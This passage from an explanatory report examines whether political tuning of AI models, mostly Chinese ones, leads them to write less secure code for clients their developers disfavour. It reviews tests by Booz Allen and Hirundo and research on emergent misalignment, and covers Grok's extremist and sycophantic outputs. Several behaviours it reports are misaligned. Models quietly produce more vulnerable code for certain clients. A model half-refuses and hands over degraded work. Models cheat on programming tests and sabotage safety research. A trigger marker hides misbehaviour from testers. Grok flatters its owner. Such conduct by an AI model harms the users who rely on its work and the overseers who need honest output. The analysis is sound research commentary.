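In May 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen ran a similar test, with the same pattern of instructions, on five newer models, four of them Chinese and the fifth Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When the client was an American federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 per cent. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 per cent, and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change. Claude's code was 18 per cent less vulnerable.

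Booz Allen says that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the American government. That count includes the model with the 5 per cent rise, and Booz Allen gives no margins of error. In a technical appendix, it says that only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, because of refusals. That is an average of fewer than eight programs for each combination of the five models and 27 wordings. The 130 per cent figure is probably too big to be due to chance, but the 5 per cent rise could easily be.

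Booz Allen's test of refusals had a better control. Its staff wrote coding tasks for American agencies in matching pairs, one concerning China and the other Russia, such as a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and one to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian group. The company's chart shows no average refusal rate above 80 per cent for the China-related tasks, which contradicts its claim that every Chinese model always refused the China-related task and accepted the Russian one. Even so, a model that will help defend a power grid against Russian hackers but not Chinese ones has lost a useful ability for political reasons.

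*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo ran in October. The company repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025), a benchmark of 392 tasks that tests whether models can write complete and secure server software. Hirundo ran each finished program, attacked it, and counted it as hackable only if an attack worked, which removes the doubts about using an AI judge.

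Qwen3-Coder wrote 190 programs for an American defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. Attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the American contractor's programs and 59 per cent of the Chinese contractor's. About 47 per cent of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with 37 per cent for neutral clients. Telling the model to follow good security practice did not eliminate the gap between the American and Chinese contractors.

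Hirundo then changed the model's weights to remove its political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the test. The company says it used no programming tasks in this retraining. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, gives the results:

| Clients compared | Flaw | Original model | Modified model | Fall in the gap, in points | Rough margin of error on the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
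| American and Chinese defence contractors | Hackable | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% | 10 | 14 |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Leaks secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% | 14 | 12 |
| American contractor and neutral clients, with security instructions | Hackable | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% | 14 | 19 |

The margins in the last column are calculated as they were for Perplexity's R1 1776, except that they combine the sampling error of all four percentages in a row. Hirundo's own tests found that the original model's three gaps were statistically significant and the modified model's were not. That is weaker evidence that the gaps shrank than it sounds, because a gap can go from just significant to not significant by chance. The fall in the gap is larger than its margin of error only for the Hong Kong group.

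The modified model also wrote somewhat safer programs for neutral clients, with leaks falling from 37 to 30 per cent. The retraining may therefore have made the model's code safer in general, which would complicate Hirundo's claim that it removed a political effect. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* adds that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral client.

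Hirundo and Booz Allen both gain if customers are worried, though that doesn't make their results false. Hirundo sells model modification, and Booz Allen, which recommends banning Chinese models from government work, offers to test them. Booz Allen's findings broadly support CrowdStrike's, but they come from different models and mostly different tasks. SecurityLab mentions an independent check that cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, while *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no outside replication by 1 November 2026. So nobody is known to have exactly repeated CrowdStrike's or Hirundo's experiment.

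Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that even the favoured Chinese contractor received hackable programs more than half the time. Anyone using this model's code would have to check it, regardless of the client. But ordinary checks may not be enough. Hirundo ran a standard code scanner on 1,840 of the programs and it flagged two, although attacks had worked against 1,144.

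### Emergent misalignment

None of the three companies has evidence that Chinese developers deliberately made their models write bad code. CrowdStrike suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly more broadly. If DeepSeek trained its model to speak badly of Falun Gong, the model may have learned to behave badly whenever the name comes up, even in a programming task.

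Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied a program with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no politics or opinions. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

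Training on the same programs did not make the model misbehave when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the original model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. That model gave alarming answers almost only when the marker was present, so it would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know about the marker.

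Later experiments found the effect with other training material. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, including models with as few as half a billion weights. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced it to patterns of internal activity that the model also used for morally dubious characters in its training text. Retraining on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests would also sabotage safety research, but was much less likely to if its training instructions had said that cheating was acceptable.

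These results make CrowdStrike's suggestion plausible because they show that the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated tasks, that a word in the request can trigger the bad behaviour, and that standard tests can miss it. The suggestion also fits CrowdStrike's finding that the smaller, Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 often showed even stronger bias, which it probably learned from the larger model's answers.

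But CrowdStrike's suggestion reverses the original experiment, in which training on bad code led to bad opinions. Nobody appears to have shown that training on political answers leads to bad code. Political refusals also differ from the examples that cause emergent misalignment, because declining to discuss Tiananmen is cautious rather than malicious. Training a model to state things it could recognise as false is closer to those examples, and Casademunt and colleagues showed that Qwen3 models can often recognise their own false answers about China. If emergent misalignment is the cause, developers who replace refusals with the official line may be making the problem worse.

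Kimi K2.5 doesn't easily fit this explanation. It refused sensitive coding tasks, citing Chinese law, yet its code for an American agency was no more vulnerable than its code for others. Political tuning therefore doesn't always damage code. It is also unclear why tuning about Falun Gong or Taiwan should affect programs for an American defence contractor, unless the model has learned a much more general hostility to Beijing's rivals.

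A simpler possibility is that the model is partly refusing. In an example from Booz Allen, MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software. It cited a rule against helping with military systems and considered refusing, but then wrote the program. The code had more bugs than usual and tried to load six software packages that don't exist. The rule concerned warfare, not China. Refusal training would explain the bad code without any learned malice, and would also explain why defence contractors get worse code from a model whose political training is mainly about other subjects.

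The two explanations make different predictions. A misaligned model should also give Tibetan clients bad medical or financial advice, while a half-refusing model should write bad code for any client it has been taught to be wary of, including weapons makers with no connection to China. CrowdStrike's tests included the Islamic State as a client, so its unpublished figures might help show which explanation is right. A better experiment would train separate copies of one model on political refusals, official answers and neutral text, then have each copy write the same programs for the same clients. On present evidence, emergent misalignment is a reasonable guess for DeepSeek-R1's results but a doubtful one for the results involving defence contractors.

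### Grok's politics

Elon Musk's company xAI is an example from a democracy, where an owner rather than a government wanted different politics. In June 2025 Musk complained that the company's chatbot, Grok, was repeating the views of the mainstream media, and promised to fix it. In early July xAI published instructions for Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

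On 8 July the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Four days later it apologised and blamed an update to the software that feeds instructions to the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, it said, and was separate from the language model. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist material, Grok therefore imitated it.

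If xAI's account is right, this was not emergent misalignment in the strict sense, because nobody had retrained the model. xAI had an interest in blaming instructions, which are easy to change, and outsiders could not inspect the software. But the speed of the change supports its account, since Grok had not posted like this a few days earlier and largely stopped when xAI intervened.

The episode resembles the laboratory results in that a few sentences meant to make Grok less politically cautious also removed its caution about Nazism, perhaps because the two kinds of caution often go together in its training text. A developer who pushes a model towards one political attitude may also get the other traits of a character who holds it. xAI had seen a cruder version of the problem in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed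 an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions requiring it to give a specific answer on a political topic.

Grok's flattery of its owner, Elon Musk, is harder to trace to politics. In November 2025 users found that it rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren treats this as evidence that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results, and doubts whether Grok's answers can be trusted when Musk's interests are at stake. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. In xAI's tests, the new version, Grok 4.1, had also been more inclined to agree with users in general than its predecessor. Nobody outside xAI has established whether the company trained the model to favour Musk or the flattery came from its instructions and from posts on X.

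None of this seems to have reduced Grok's capability. xAI's political changes briefly ruined many of Grok's answers, but they did not make its models worse at mathematics. On 9 July, one day after the Hitler posts, xAI released Grok 4, which immediately ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. The episode did not deter the Pentagon, which less than a week later announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

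### Do foreign customers mind?

Political tuning could still drive away a developer's customers, leaving it with less money for chips and staff. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an East Asia Forum article that calls this loss a "stability tax". According to the article, large companies mostly contract with American providers, and consumers outside China overwhelmingly choose American models. Estimated downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

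The fall in downloads is poor evidence about the effect of censorship, because the app was just as censored when 171 million people downloaded it. Much of the interest in 2025 was curiosity about a new product, and DeepSeek has since faced stronger competitors. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, have barred DeepSeek from official systems, but they may object to where their data goes rather than to the chatbot's censorship.

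ChinaFile argued in March 2026 that censorship was not deterring foreign adoption of Chinese AI models. Reporters and researchers who tested Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023 found the censorship that critics had predicted, but the chatbot was also weak, and Baidu's chief executive called it "not perfect" at the launch. Once Chinese companies had competitive models, people abroad used them despite the same kind of censorship.

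Developers' use of Chinese models also suggests that censorship does not repel most buyers. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than those of any other country, according to Luria, and 70 per cent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times, and Luria's company benefits if Chinese models seem popular. But some American companies are known to use them. Cursor, a programming company, built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

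*Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), attributes the growing use of Chinese models abroad to their efficiency, capability and low cost. A business that uses a model to write a program or summarize an invoice rarely encounters the political restrictions, and can choose a model on price. Restrictions in American models can also drive customers away. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Hugging Face did so while defending itself against an autonomous cyberattack, because the safeguards on American models interfered with its work.

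Nathan Lambert, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. The reasons include fear of hidden flaws in generated code and of Chinese political values influencing Western business systems. This applies even to companies that run the models on their own computers and know that the weights can't send anything back to China. Such companies might also avoid an uncensored Chinese model, so political tuning may not account for all the lost business.

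The coding studies could add to that damage, because they make political tuning a security concern as well as a complaint about chatbots. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, cited CrowdStrike's research as evidence that the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. House committees have since begun investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models.

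Political bias from a Chinese model can also affect customers who don't know they are using one. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, another article from Hirundo, Leybovich (2026) tested small models that decide which requests an AI system should accept. Many of them are built on Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than matching requests about other places. The gap was 23 points for another Qwen-based model, 5 for Google's, and almost zero for OpenAI's. Google's result shows that a model can have some of this bias without Chinese tuning.

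Hirundo says its patch reduced the bias by 46 to 82 per cent and that no model lost more than a point of accuracy on 110,520 other requests. But MPF reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. As long as somebody can remove most of the bias cheaply, foreign businesses can use Chinese models without accepting all of their politics, although the Chinese developer still loses buyers who don't trust the patch.
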